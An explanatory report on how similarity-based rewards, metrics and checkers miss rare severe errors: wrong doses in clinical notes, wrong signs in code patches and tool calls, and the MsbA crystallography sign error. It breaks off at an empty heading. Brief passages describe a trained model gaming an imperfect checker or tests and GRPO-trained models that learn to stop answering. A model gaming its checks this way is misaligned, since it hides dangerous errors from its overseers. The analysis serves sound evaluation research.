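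*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that under GRPO, the model ends up answering only occasionally when its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, at a rate that depends on the group size and not on the penalty. Below 50%, it stops answering altogether. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal, so they provide no gradient toward answering again.

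### Training against an imperfect checker

The hospital's checker in the earlier example caught 95% of fatal errors, but about 98% of its alarms were false. If training penalties came from this checker, about 98% of them would fall on notes with no fatal error. A group of eight notes would contain a false alarm 34% of the time and a fatal error 0.8% of the time.

Random false alarms would mostly cancel out over many groups. But if the checker always wrongly flagged "every Monday", for example, the model would learn to avoid a correct way of giving the schedule.

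The errors that the checker misses are a more serious problem. In 100,000 notes with 100 fatal errors, it would catch 95 and miss five. If training eliminated nine tenths of the errors it can catch and none of the others, about 14.5 would remain. Screening the notes with the same checker would then catch 9.5 of those, or 66%, and the other five would still reach patients. The same number would reach patients if the hospital used the checker only to screen finished notes and not for training.

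Training would help more if the model learned from the errors the checker catches to avoid other errors in methotrexate schedules too. It would make things worse if the model learned to write "every day" because the checker recognizes only "daily". A second checker not used in training could show which had happened.

### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure the difference. Several of the studies did this for their penalties:

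| Study | Change to the reward | Errors | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Add a veto to the basic system | Violations fall from 7.6% to 2.8% | Care quality falls from 0.74 to 0.72 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Add a veto to the improved system | Violations fall from 6.8% to 2.1% | No loss of quality |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Replace equal weights with 1, 1.5 and 2 | False claims per caption fall from 2.18 to 1.32 | Missing facts rise from 0.49 to 0.92 |
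| *Baichuan-M3* | Add training on checked claims | Refuted claims fall from 4.68% to 2.45% | HealthBench score falls from 66.2 to 65.1 |

The caregiving study gives the clearest evidence for a veto because only the veto changed in each comparison. Its results also suggest that a veto works best alongside a reward that trains the model to do the task well. The last two rows show fewer false statements, but mild and dangerous ones are counted equally. Baichuan's report lists rare high-risk errors among the problems Baichuan has not solved.

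An average score can hide a decline on high-risk cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained a diagnostic model with GRPO on outcomes alone. The model's average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test set had only two high-risk cases, so the fall proves little about the method.

None of these studies shows that a severity penalty or a veto reduced severe errors in actual use. They tested their models on benchmarks, simulated patients or clinicians playing patients. In the psychiatric study, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 pairs of interviews. The share of interviews with an inappropriate treatment fell from 20.0% to 11.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 256 simulated cases gave clearer results, but they were deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't apply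 to ordinary patients. Even zero failures in 256 independent cases would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%, which is twelve times the rate of one fatal error in 1,000 notes.

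## Pharmacology and the wrong dose

Most of the danger in a prescription lies in a number, a unit and a frequency. Each is only a few characters long, and an error in any of them can multiply the dose while the rest of the text stays correct.

### Small slips and large doses

Each of these changes replaces a single word of an instruction:

| Intended | Written | Effect on the dose |
|---|---|---|
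| 1.0 mg | 10 mg | 10 times as much |
| 100 micrograms | 100 milligrams | 1,000 times as much |
| 500 mg | 500 g | 1,000 times as much |
| 10 mg once weekly | 10 mg once daily | 7 times as much |
| 10 mg | 10 milligrams | None |

In a 40-word note, every row would cost the same 0.025 on ROUGE-1.

People make these mistakes too. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing milligrams with grams among the typical errors in physician-written records. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organization that collects reports of medication errors, advises prescribers to write "1 mg" and never "1.0 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point sees "10 mg".

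The institute also lists abbreviations to avoid. Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *Large language models management of medications*, and it used several of them. It wrote "1 T" for one tablet and "SC" for an injection under the skin. It also made up "QIDAC", which would mean four times a day with meals.

A smaller dosing error can be more dangerous than a larger one if the patient is less likely to notice it. A patient whose thyroid tablets contain 100 micrograms each would need 1,000 of them to take 100 milligrams, and would probably call the pharmacy first. Taking methotrexate every day instead of every week is a sevenfold error, but it is easy to make and can be fatal.

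### A standard scale of harm

Hospitals commonly grade medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body. It has nine categories, shown here with invented outcomes for answer A, the note that says "daily":

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The hospital adopts a model that confuses schedules |
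| B | An error that doesn't reach the patient | A pharmacist corrects the note |
| C | Reaches the patient without harm | The patient ignores the note and keeps to the weekly schedule |
| D | Needs monitoring to confirm no harm, or action to prevent it | The patient takes one extra dose, and blood tests are normal |
| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | Mouth ulcers |
| F | Temporary harm that causes or prolongs a hospital stay | A treatable infection |
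| G | Permanent harm | Lasting organ damage |
| H | Needs action to sustain life | Intensive care |
| I | Death | Fatal bone marrow failure |

The same wrong word can fall into any category from B to I, depending on who notices it and when. The index therefore suits incident reports better than tests of models, in which no patient acts on the answer. A tester has to grade the harm an answer could do, as Zhu and colleagues did on a scale from 0 to 7, where 4 means potential for permanent harm and 7 means potential for death.

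Category B errors matter for estimating how often a model makes dangerous errors. If pharmacists corrected 95 of 100 notes containing fatal errors and the hospital counted only patients who came to harm, the model would seem at least 20 times safer than it was.

### A tenfold overdose with a perfect cosine

*LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, contains an unusually clear example of a similarity score that ignores a dangerous error. It tested 14 language models on 2,000 patient cases, asking for a diagnosis, a treatment principle, a list of herbs and a dose for each herb. One of the two dose scores is the cosine similarity between the list of doses in the output and the list in the reference. A herb that appears in only one list gets a dose of zero in the other.

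The cosine ignores the length of a vector. If $d$ is the list of reference doses and a model multiplies every dose by ten, the score is

$$\cos(10d,d)=\frac{10\,|d|^2}{10\,|d|\,|d|}=1$$

The benchmark also reports the mean absolute error, the average difference in grams between matched herbs, and this does catch the overdose. The table compares the two scores for an invented prescription of four herbs, at 12, 9, 6 and 3 grams:

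| Doses in the output (g) | Cosine | Mean absolute error (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 6, 3 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 120, 90, 60, 30 (all ten times too high) | 1 | 67.5 |
| 18, 9, 6, 3 (first herb half as much again) | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 12, 9, 6, 9 (last herb tripled) | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 12, 9, 6, none (last herb left out) | 0.98 | 0 |

A training reward based on this cosine would give the tenfold overdose full marks and rank it above all three smaller mistakes.

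Hua and colleagues chose the cosine to measure whether a model gets the proportions right, which matters in a tradition where doctors adjust whole formulas to the patient. They present the two scores as complementary. But they found that the dosing errors were concentrated in "global scaling", which the cosine can't detect because the proportions are nearly right even though all the doses are too large or too small.

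The overall ranking doesn't reflect it either, because each model's average score includes the cosine but not the absolute error. A model could multiply every dose in the benchmark by ten without lowering its average.

The published cosines are probably weak evidence about dosing. If every herb had the same dose, the cosine for $m$ matching herbs would be $m/\sqrt{|S||R|}$, where $|S|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of herbs in the output and the reference. That is close to the F1 score for choosing the right herbs, and the two published scores are similar. Out of 100, GPT-5 had an F1 of 31.9 and a cosine of 31.4, and DeepSeek-R1 had 32.3 and 30.9.

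The absolute error also has weaknesses. It treats a gram of a mild herb the same as a gram of a poisonous one, so in the table, tripling the last herb produces the same 1.5-gram error as modestly increasing the first. When none of a model's herbs match the reference, the benchmark sets the error to zero. TCMChat, a specialized model, scored 0.0 because it matched almost no herbs, and Hua and colleagues warn readers not to mistake this for accuracy.

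Averaging also hides a rare overdose. The larger models had an average error of about 4.2 grams. If one of the 2,000 cases had an error of 67.5 grams instead, the average would rise by 0.03 grams, too little to show reliably in a table with one decimal place. To catch it, a checker would have to compare each output dose with its reference dose and flag any case where the largest ratio exceeds a limit such as two.

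### The right dose for a different tablet

A dose can match the reference exactly and still be wrong, because drugs come in several formulations. An immediate-release tablet delivers its drug at once, and a sustained-release or extended-release tablet delivers it over many hours.

In the summer of 2025, Henry and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked for a complete order for each, with the dose, route and frequency. The prompt included five correct examples, and two pharmacists checked the results. Six of the 38 orders had drug errors, and only 25 had neither a drug error nor a problem with abbreviations.

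For the antidepressant bupropion, GPT-4o wrote 150 mg twice daily, which suits the sustained-release tablet. But the order didn't mention sustained release, and the pharmacists graded it as an order for the immediate-release drug, which has no 150 mg tablet and needs three or four doses a day. The order for the heart drug diltiazem had the same problem. 60 mg twice daily would be appropriate for the 12-hour extended-release form, but patients take the immediate-release form four times a day.

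If the reference were "Bupropion SR 150 mg PO BID" (sustained release, by mouth, twice a day), the order without "SR" would still score 0.91 (10/11) on ROUGE-1. A checker that compared only the drug, dose and frequency would pass it. The form also needs a field for the formulation, and the checker needs a list of the tablets that exist.

When asked for every US formulation of 290 drugs, GPT-4o gave a complete and correct answer for 138. It left out 358 formulations and invented 330. Drugs with more than ten formulations averaged 6.1 errors, compared with 0.8 for those with fewer than five.

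Henry and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could find the one interacting pair in a list of drugs, if there was one. They scored some of these answers by word overlap, which is a poor measure for this task. If the reference is "warfarin and aspirin", the equally correct answer "aspirin and warfarin" scores 1 on ROUGE-1 but only 1/3 on ROUGE-L, because the order differs. An answer with both drugs wrong also scores 1/3 on ROUGE-L, because it still matches the word "and".

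The result was clearer in the share of correct answers, which rose from 54.7% when GPT-4o answered from memory to 69.2% when it could search the web. But it also raised many more false alarms with search. On lists with no interaction, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 40%.

### Potassium

Potassium is a routine treatment, but a wrong dose can kill because too little or too much potassium in the blood disturbs the heart's rhythm. *Don’t stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat on 20 cases of low potassium that a panel of clinicians had written. The model answered questions about the target potassium level, dose, route, frequency of blood tests and other treatment, and rated its own confidence. The researchers ran each case three times with the panel's dosing guideline and three times without it.

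Average accuracy rose from 45% without the guideline to 65% with it, and errors fell from 165 to 104. These figures are consistent with 300 graded answers in each condition (five clinical questions for each of 20 cases, run three times). The most common errors concerned the dose and the other treatments.

Harm scores also fell with the guideline but were considerable in both conditions. This result is useful because giving a model the relevant rules is easy, but a 35% error rate is far too high for a model that orders potassium without supervision. According to the study, an earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, makes potassium dosing look much easier than it is on a ward because it tests only a single rule.

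GPT-5-chat expressed high confidence in every response, even though it labeled at least three quarters of the cases highly complex. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a pharmacist would therefore have sent none.

Some of the errors may be defensible differences in practice. When 54 other clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management only 66.8% of the time. The harm scores are a better guide to safety than the accuracy figures, which measure agreement with one panel. In those figures, a disagreement about when to repeat a blood test counts as an error just as a dangerous dose does.

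### Better records with more harm

Zhu and colleagues compared models with physicians on a less direct task, writing the record of a senior physician's first ward round. They used the charts of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 each wrote a record from the earlier notes, and three senior emergency physicians graded these and the original records without knowing who or what had written them.

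| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 25 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Average potential harm, 0 to 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Records with potential harm of 4 or more | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek's records had the highest quality score, but also the most errors and the most potential harm. DeepSeek did especially well on alternative diagnoses and prognosis, which the quality form weighted as heavily as the treatment plan. A hospital that chose by quality score alone would pick the most potentially harmful of the three.

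The paper's statistics for harm need correcting, however. It reports a significant difference in high-harm records, with a p-value of 0.02. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were alike.) An ordinary chi-square test on counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports no significant difference in average harm (p = 0.38), but its averages and standard deviations imply a difference far too large for chance. If those numbers are right, the models' records were more harmful on average, and the evidence about the worst records is weaker than the paper suggests.

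Most of the models' errors were omissions, as in NOHARM. Both models left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations. Invented content was about as common in the physicians' records as in the models'. In one case, GPT-5.1 ordered first-level nursing care for a critically ill patient who needed special-level care.

Developers can use this kind of grading while they are still building a system. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a taxonomy of errors in medical summaries, a procedure for comparing successive versions of a system and a separate assessment of harm. The separate assessment matters because a new prompt could halve the number of errors by removing only harmless ones.

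### Tools already in use

The company behind OpenEvidence, an AI medical search tool, says that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study that found the tool made dosing mistakes for a heart medication. Its errors also included a dangerously high dose and a summary of research that didn't apply to the question. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

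Doximity, a US company that sells AI tools to hospitals, published its own dosing study in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that general AI models make many dosing errors and that its new verification tool does better. Doximity has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it may well be right. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reports that the company is making clinical reliability a major part of its pitch against competitors. A hospital would need the test questions, the definition of a dangerous error and grades from outside reviewers before it could rely on the comparison.

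AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note for the patient's record. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several errors by these tools that Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, collected in 2026. One patient's test result said "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Removing one word from an 80-word letter would leave its ROUGE-1 score at 0.994.

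Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug, and a fourth left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Patients were often the ones who noticed these errors.

A checker could catch some of these errors by comparing the note with a transcript of the consultation, which would not mention Prozac. The reward based on medical concepts would also count the swapped drug as a mismatch. But if the scribe misheard the drug's name, the transcript would contain the same error, and the checker would need the prescription or the recording.

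Healthwatch's cases can't give an error rate because they have no denominator. England's health service uses 27 AI scribes, and a list of complaints can't show which scribe makes the most errors or how many errors nobody noticed. The UK medicines regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices, so they don't have to pass the safety tests for such devices before doctors use them.

### What doctors catch

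Hospitals usually rely on the doctor who signs a note to correct it. A randomized trial in a children's emergency department tested how well this works for discharge summaries. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results, which were posted as a preprint on medRxiv. The researchers randomized 153 children and analyzed 117 cases, 58 with a draft from a language model and 59 with a conventional template.

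The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out incorrectly (27%). An added statement may surprise a doctor who remembers the patient, while a wrong expansion can look like ordinary medical language. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

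Reviewers found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in the 58 final records. That is reassuring about common errors, but by the rule of three, it rules out only rates of serious discrepancies above about 5%.

The trial also suggests that the hospital's pharmacist may catch fewer errors than the earlier calculations assumed. In that example, the checker flagged 95 of the 100 fatal errors in 100,000 notes. If the pharmacist recognized only 27% of those, about 69 would reach patients, in addition to the five that the checker missed. A pharmacist should do better than that if the checker highlights the suspicious words, because the doctors in the trial had to find the errors themselves. The pharmacist would lose much of this advantage if the checker flagged a whole note without giving a reason.

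### Dose-range checks

Hospitals and pharmacies used automatic checks on doses long before language models. A dose-range check looks up the lowest and highest usual dose of a drug and raises an alarm if an order falls outside them. For a drug that doctors dose by body weight, an order passes if

$$L\le\frac{d\,f}{w}\le U$$

where $d$ is the single dose, $f$ is the number of doses per day, $w$ is the patient's weight, and $L$ and $U$ are the limits. The check needs no reference answer and ignores wording, so it would treat answer B and the pharmacist's note alike.

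Its value depends on what it counts. Answer A's single dose of 10 mg is normal for methotrexate, so a check on single doses would pass it. A check on the weekly total would find 70 mg, well above the 25 mg that doctors rarely exceed for arthritis. The table compares these two checks with a comparison against the patient's prescription, which says 10 mg once weekly:

| Error | Single dose | Weekly total | Prescription |
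|---|---|---|---|
| "100 mg" for "10 mg" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Daily" for "weekly" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "15 mg" for "10 mg" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Correct copy of a prescription that is unsafe for the patient's kidneys | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The limits also have to depend on why the patient is taking the drug, so the checker needs that information. Cancer specialists sometimes give methotrexate in doses hundreds of times as large as those for arthritis. If a hospital used one upper limit for all its patients, it would have to allow those doses, and would therefore also allow a tenfold overdose for arthritis.

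The hardest case is a plausible dose for the wrong patient. Suppose the upper limit for a medicine is 15 mg per kilogram in a single dose. A 500 mg tablet gives a 70 kg adult about 7 mg per kilogram, but it gives a 10 kg toddler 50 mg per kilogram. A check that uses the child's weight catches this if the weight is correct. But if someone enters the toddler's 22 pounds as 22 kilograms, the check will accept up to 330 mg, more than twice the safe dose. A check for potassium also needs recent blood tests, because a dose that helps a patient with a low level could be lethal to one whose kidneys are failing and whose level is already high.

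Range checks also do little to catch doses that are too low or incomplete unless someone writes rules for them. None of GPT-4o's six faulty orders was an obvious overdose, and a check with only upper limits would probably have passed them all. Two orders gave an immediate-release drug too seldom, and a third did the same with hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. Another, for eye drops, left out the strength. Catching these errors takes minimum frequencies, required fields and a list of real formulations.

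Tighter limits catch more errors but also flag more unusual doses that a specialist chose deliberately. Comparing the note with the prescription avoids many of these false alarms, because a deliberate high dose appears in both. But if a doctor had prescribed daily methotrexate by mistake, the note would match the prescription, and only the check on the weekly total would catch the error.

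## Software and the wrong sign

A single wrong character in a program can also cause an overdose. But a developer can run a program before anyone relies on it, which a pharmacist can't do with a discharge note.

### One character in a patch

Suppose a hospital's pump lets patients give themselves a painkiller by pressing a button, up to 10 mg a day. The program has a bug, because it never reduces the amount a patient may still have. A developer writes a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) of 400 characters, including these three lines:

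```
if dose <= remaining:
    remaining -= dose
    give(dose)
```

The operator "-=" subtracts the dose from the remaining allowance. A model writes the same patch with "+=", which adds the dose instead. Every dose now raises the patient's allowance, so the pump will never refuse another dose of the same size. On another attempt, the model counts how much the patient has received:

```
if given + dose <= limit:
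    given += dose
    give(dose)
```

This patch is correct. It also contains "+=", but here the amount given should increase. A checker that only searched for "+=" would flag both patches.

The programming language Python comes with a tool, difflib, that can compare two texts character by character. It finds the longest run of characters that both texts contain, searches again on either side of that run, and continues until nothing more matches. If $M$ characters match and the two texts have $T$ characters in total, the score is

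$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

The dangerous patch matches the developer's in 399 of 400 characters, so it scores 798/800, or 0.9975. The three lines of the safe alternative match in 42 of 58 characters and score 0.72. The dangerous patch also scores higher than the whole safe patch, which would score 0.96 if its other lines were identical to the developer's and 0.72 if the model had rewritten them to the same extent.

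### Training on human patches

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used this score as a training reward. The team, mostly at Meta, collected bug fixes from GitHub, a site where developers share code. For each bug, the model received the report and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote a patch. A patch in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and any other patch received its difflib similarity to the human patch, from 0 to 1.

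The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, using 16 attempts per bug and about 820,000 attempts in total. Computing the reward never required running the code. Earlier projects had run tests during training, but mostly on competition problems, which are short and self-contained. Real software takes substantial resources to run, and many projects lack a ready-made environment for it.

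The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. That was the best published result for a model of its size in early 2025, though leading models now do far better. It also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. For example, its score on one test of reasoning about what code does rose from 60.5% to 71.6%. A model that had only learned to imitate the look of patches probably wouldn't have made that gain.

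The 41.0% did depend on running code, however. For each problem, the model wrote 500 patches, and the system used tests that the model had also written to choose one. A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and a single attempt:

| Model | Edits in the correct format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
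| After training on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the similarity-trained model's gain over the original came from learning the format. The original solved 44% of the problems for which it wrote a readable edit, compared with 36% for the similarity-trained model, although the original's may have been easier problems. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison because it and the similarity-trained model both nearly always got the format right. The similarity-trained model solved 26 more problems than the fine-tuned model, but this lead could be partly due to chance.

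Wei and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if the patch matched the human one exactly and 0 otherwise. Models learned the format about equally well with either reward, but those trained with the similarity reward became better at repairing bugs. Developers can fix the same bug in many ways, so the average all-or-nothing reward was still near zero at the end of training, and most groups of attempts gave the model nothing to learn from.

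This is good evidence that a graded similarity reward beats exact matching. It doesn't show that similarity beats tests, because a test would accept the patch that counts doses given, while an exact match would reject it. The study also didn't count dangerous errors separately. If a group contained one dangerous "+=" patch and 15 correct patches that each scored 0.72, the "+=" patch would get an advantage of +3.87 and each correct patch would get −0.26.

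Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward may discourage correct solutions that look different, and planned to add code execution. Developers have since packaged many real software projects with everything needed to run them. By 2026, running tests had become a standard source of reward for coding models.

### Metrics made for code

Researchers have designed similarity scores for code. One of them, CodeBLEU (2020), averages four scores. The first is ordinary BLEU, and the second is a version of BLEU that gives more weight to keywords such as "if" and "return". The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares their data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from.

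The last two scores should recognize equivalent code more easily than BLEU does. Renaming `remaining` to `allowance` throughout would not lower the data-flow score, because the metric replaces variable names with placeholders. But they also miss the wrong sign, because `remaining -= dose` and `remaining += dose` both update a variable, and each computes the new value of `remaining` from its old value and `dose`.

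If the 400-character patch has 100 tokens, one wrong token lowers BLEU by about 0.025 and keyword-weighted BLEU by a similar or smaller amount. The structure and data-flow scores stay at 1, so CodeBLEU falls only to about 0.99. That is roughly half the drop in plain BLEU, even though CodeBLEU's designers added data flow to capture what a program means. A version of CodeBLEU that recorded operators would detect the change but still count it as one difference among many.

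CodeBERTScore uses BERTScore's method with a model trained on code, so it also averages over tokens. If "+=" had a cosine of 0.8 with "-=" and everything else matched perfectly, the dangerous patch would score 0.998. The surrounding vectors would have to shift a great deal for this patch to score below a rewritten one.

### One wrong argument

Models increasingly act through tool calls, which are requests to another program to do something. A call has a name and a set of labeled values, or arguments, such as a patient number and a dose. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, trained small models to make such calls with a reward that compares them with a reference one argument at a time. The similarity of a call $p$ to its reference $g$ is

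$$\text{sim}(p,g)=\frac{\sum_k s(p_k,g_k)}{\text{number of different arguments in either call}}$$

The sum covers the arguments that both calls contain. For a number or a true-or-false value, $s$ is 1 if the values are equal and 0 otherwise. For text, $s$ is the ROUGE-L score. This reward is much stricter about doses than a score for the whole text would be, since a call with a dose of 20 gets no credit for that argument when the reference has 2.

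The call as a whole still gets most of the credit. Suppose the reference call has four arguments: a patient number, the drug "morphine", a dose of 2 mg and the note "check breathing every hour".

| Change to the call | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The number 20 in place of 2 for the dose | 0.75 |
| The text "20 mg" in place of "2 mg" for the dose | 0.875 |
| An extra argument that switches off the dose limit | 0.80 |
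| "Monitor respiration hourly" in place of the note | 0.75 |

A tenfold overdose lowers the similarity reward as much as a harmless rewording of the note. If the program stores the dose as text, the overdose lowers the reward only half as much, because "mg" still matches. Switching off the dose limit lowers the reward less than rewording the note does, since all four original arguments remain correct. In an answer with ten calls, nine of them correct, the error would lower the reward even less.

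The training results nevertheless favor similarity. Ni and colleagues first taught a model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, then compared several rewards. On ACEBench, a test that uses a different call format from the training data, the model scored 39.0 before reinforcement learning, 35.7 after training on an all-or-nothing reward and 53.0 after training on similarity. On another test, BFCL, the two rewards gave similar scores, 51.1 and 51.7. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference on ACEBench to the all-or-nothing reward penalizing correct calls that were written differently.

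The 53.0 probably overstates the gain somewhat. When Ni and colleagues varied two settings of the earlier imitation stage, the final ACEBench score ranged from 47.8 to 53.0. Even the lowest score is well above the all-or-nothing reward's 35.7, so the advantage seems real. But both benchmarks measure how often calls are right and don't distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong note.

A developer could keep the graded reward and add a veto for errors in the arguments that matter most. This is easier for tool calls than for prose because the arguments are already labeled, so the program doesn't have to search for the dose. The developer still has to decide which arguments are critical, including optional ones that most correct calls leave out, such as the switch for the dose limit.

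### What tests notice

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are the critical-span checkers of software. They ignore how the code looks, so they can reject the "+=" patch and accept the one that counts doses given. But each test judges only the situation it tries:

| Test with a 10 mg limit | Developer's patch | "+=" patch | Patch that counts doses given |
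|---|---|---|---|
| The pump gives a first dose of 4 mg | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The pump refuses a first dose of 12 mg | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The pump gives two doses of 4 mg and refuses a third | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A common measure of test quality is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The first test alone reaches 100% coverage because it runs all three lines of the patch, but it does not detect the fault because nothing goes wrong until the patient presses the button again. After three doses of 4 mg, the patient has received 12 mg and the "+=" patch has raised the allowance to 22 mg.

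A test-based reward can also dilute a severe error if the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose a project has 20 tests and only one of them repeats a dose. The "+=" patch would score 0.95, while a safe patch that failed two tests because of the wording of an on-screen message would score 0.90. An all-or-nothing reward would give both patches 0, which removes the dangerous patch's advantage but doesn't reflect how much worse it is. Giving 0 to any patch that fails a dosing test, and partial credit for the other tests, would rank the two correctly.

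Testing software with random inputs can easily miss a rare fault, just as a random sample of discharge notes can miss a rare error. Developers therefore pick inputs where they expect trouble, such as zero, negative numbers, values exactly at a limit and repeated actions.

More tests don't necessarily help if they all come from the same source. When Wei and colleagues let their system use more of the model's own tests, the share of problems solved rose from 38.8% to 41.0%, but 30 tests did no better than 20. One likely reason is that a model tends to repeat itself, so its later tests mostly covered the same cases as the earlier ones. A model that misunderstands a bug report can also write both a wrong patch and a test that expects the wrong result.

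### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would notice a small fault in the code. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the developer knows of a specific fault that the tests would miss.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. For the pump, one could make five mutants of the developer's three lines and try the tests from the table above, then add a fourth test in which the pump must give a first dose of exactly 10 mg:

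| Change to the code | First two tests | First three tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-=" becomes "+=" | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The line with "-=" disappears | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "<=" becomes "<" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "<=" becomes ">=" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The line with "give" disappears | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | 40% | 80% | 100% |

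The first two tests have full coverage but a mutation score of only 40%. The surviving mutants show which tests are missing. Catching the "+=" mutant requires a test with repeated doses, and catching the "<" mutant requires a test at the limit.

Mutation testing is useful here because the faults it introduces are as small as the errors that similarity scores miss. A developer who wants to use tests as a training reward can run mutation testing on them first. If a mutant with the wrong sign passes the tests, they won't penalize a model for making the same error, and the model may even learn to write whatever the tests allow.

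Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 to 10 in steps of one, it makes no difference whether the program continues while the count is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". Someone has to recognize such mutants and exclude them, or the score will look too low. Running every test on every mutant also takes a lot of computing time in a large project.

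The mutation score also counts all faults equally. Tests can catch 99 of 100 mutants and still miss the one that removes the dose limit. A version that accounted for severity would give mutants in dosing code more weight, or require the tests to catch all of them. Mutation testing can also only alter code that exists. If the developer forgot to reset the allowance at midnight, no small change to the three lines would reveal the omission.

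### Mirror-image proteins

A wrong sign in a program misled structural biologists for about five years. From 2001 to 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that move substances across cell membranes. Such proteins interest medical researchers because they help bacteria and cancer cells resist drugs.

Crystallographers work out a protein's structure by sending X-rays through a crystal and measuring the pattern of spots. Some spots come in pairs with slightly different intensities, and the sign of that difference helps to tell the structure from its mirror image. A program in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each pair. According to the retraction notice, which Dima quotes in a post on a crystallographers' mailing list, it converted "I+ and I-" into "F- and F+". If $F_+$ and $F_-$ are the amplitudes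 that the program should have calculated, the later steps received

$$F_- - F_+=-(F_+-F_-)$$

Every difference had the right size but the wrong sign, a mistake that barely changes the usual quality scores. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) reproduces it deliberately with data from two other proteins. For one, a correlation that crystallographers use to judge their results was 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. For the other, the figures were 64.8% and 64.3%. The data with the wrong signs produced an equally clear picture of the protein's mirror image.

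The data for the first MsbA structure were coarse, and at that resolution it is very hard to see which way a protein's spirals turn. With sharper data, someone would probably have noticed that the picture was mirrored, because the mirror image would require mirror-image amino acids, which proteins almost never contain. Chang's group built a normal protein into the mirrored picture, so nearly every atom ended up in the wrong place.

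The free R factor measures how far a structure disagrees with data that the researchers held back from the fitting. For the first MsbA structure it was 45%, which is high. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which lowered it to 38%. The corrected structure later reached 31%. The high overall score indicated a problem but couldn't identify a wrong sign as the cause, and using a more flexible model made the problem less obvious.

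The error came to light in 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein. Chang's group withdrew three papers from the journal *Science* in *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006), and two more retractions followed in other journals. *Retractions unsettle structural bio* (Gawrylewski) reports that other scientists had cited the five papers 729 times by then. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who knew of a researcher whose grant application had failed because his data contradicted the published structures, though the data may well have been right.

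A simple test could have caught the swap by checking that the brighter spot of each pair still had the larger value after the conversion. Outsiders had little chance to run such a test because the source code was not available, and Dima notes that the 2001 paper named only standard programs in its description of the data processing.

### Three withdrawn proofs

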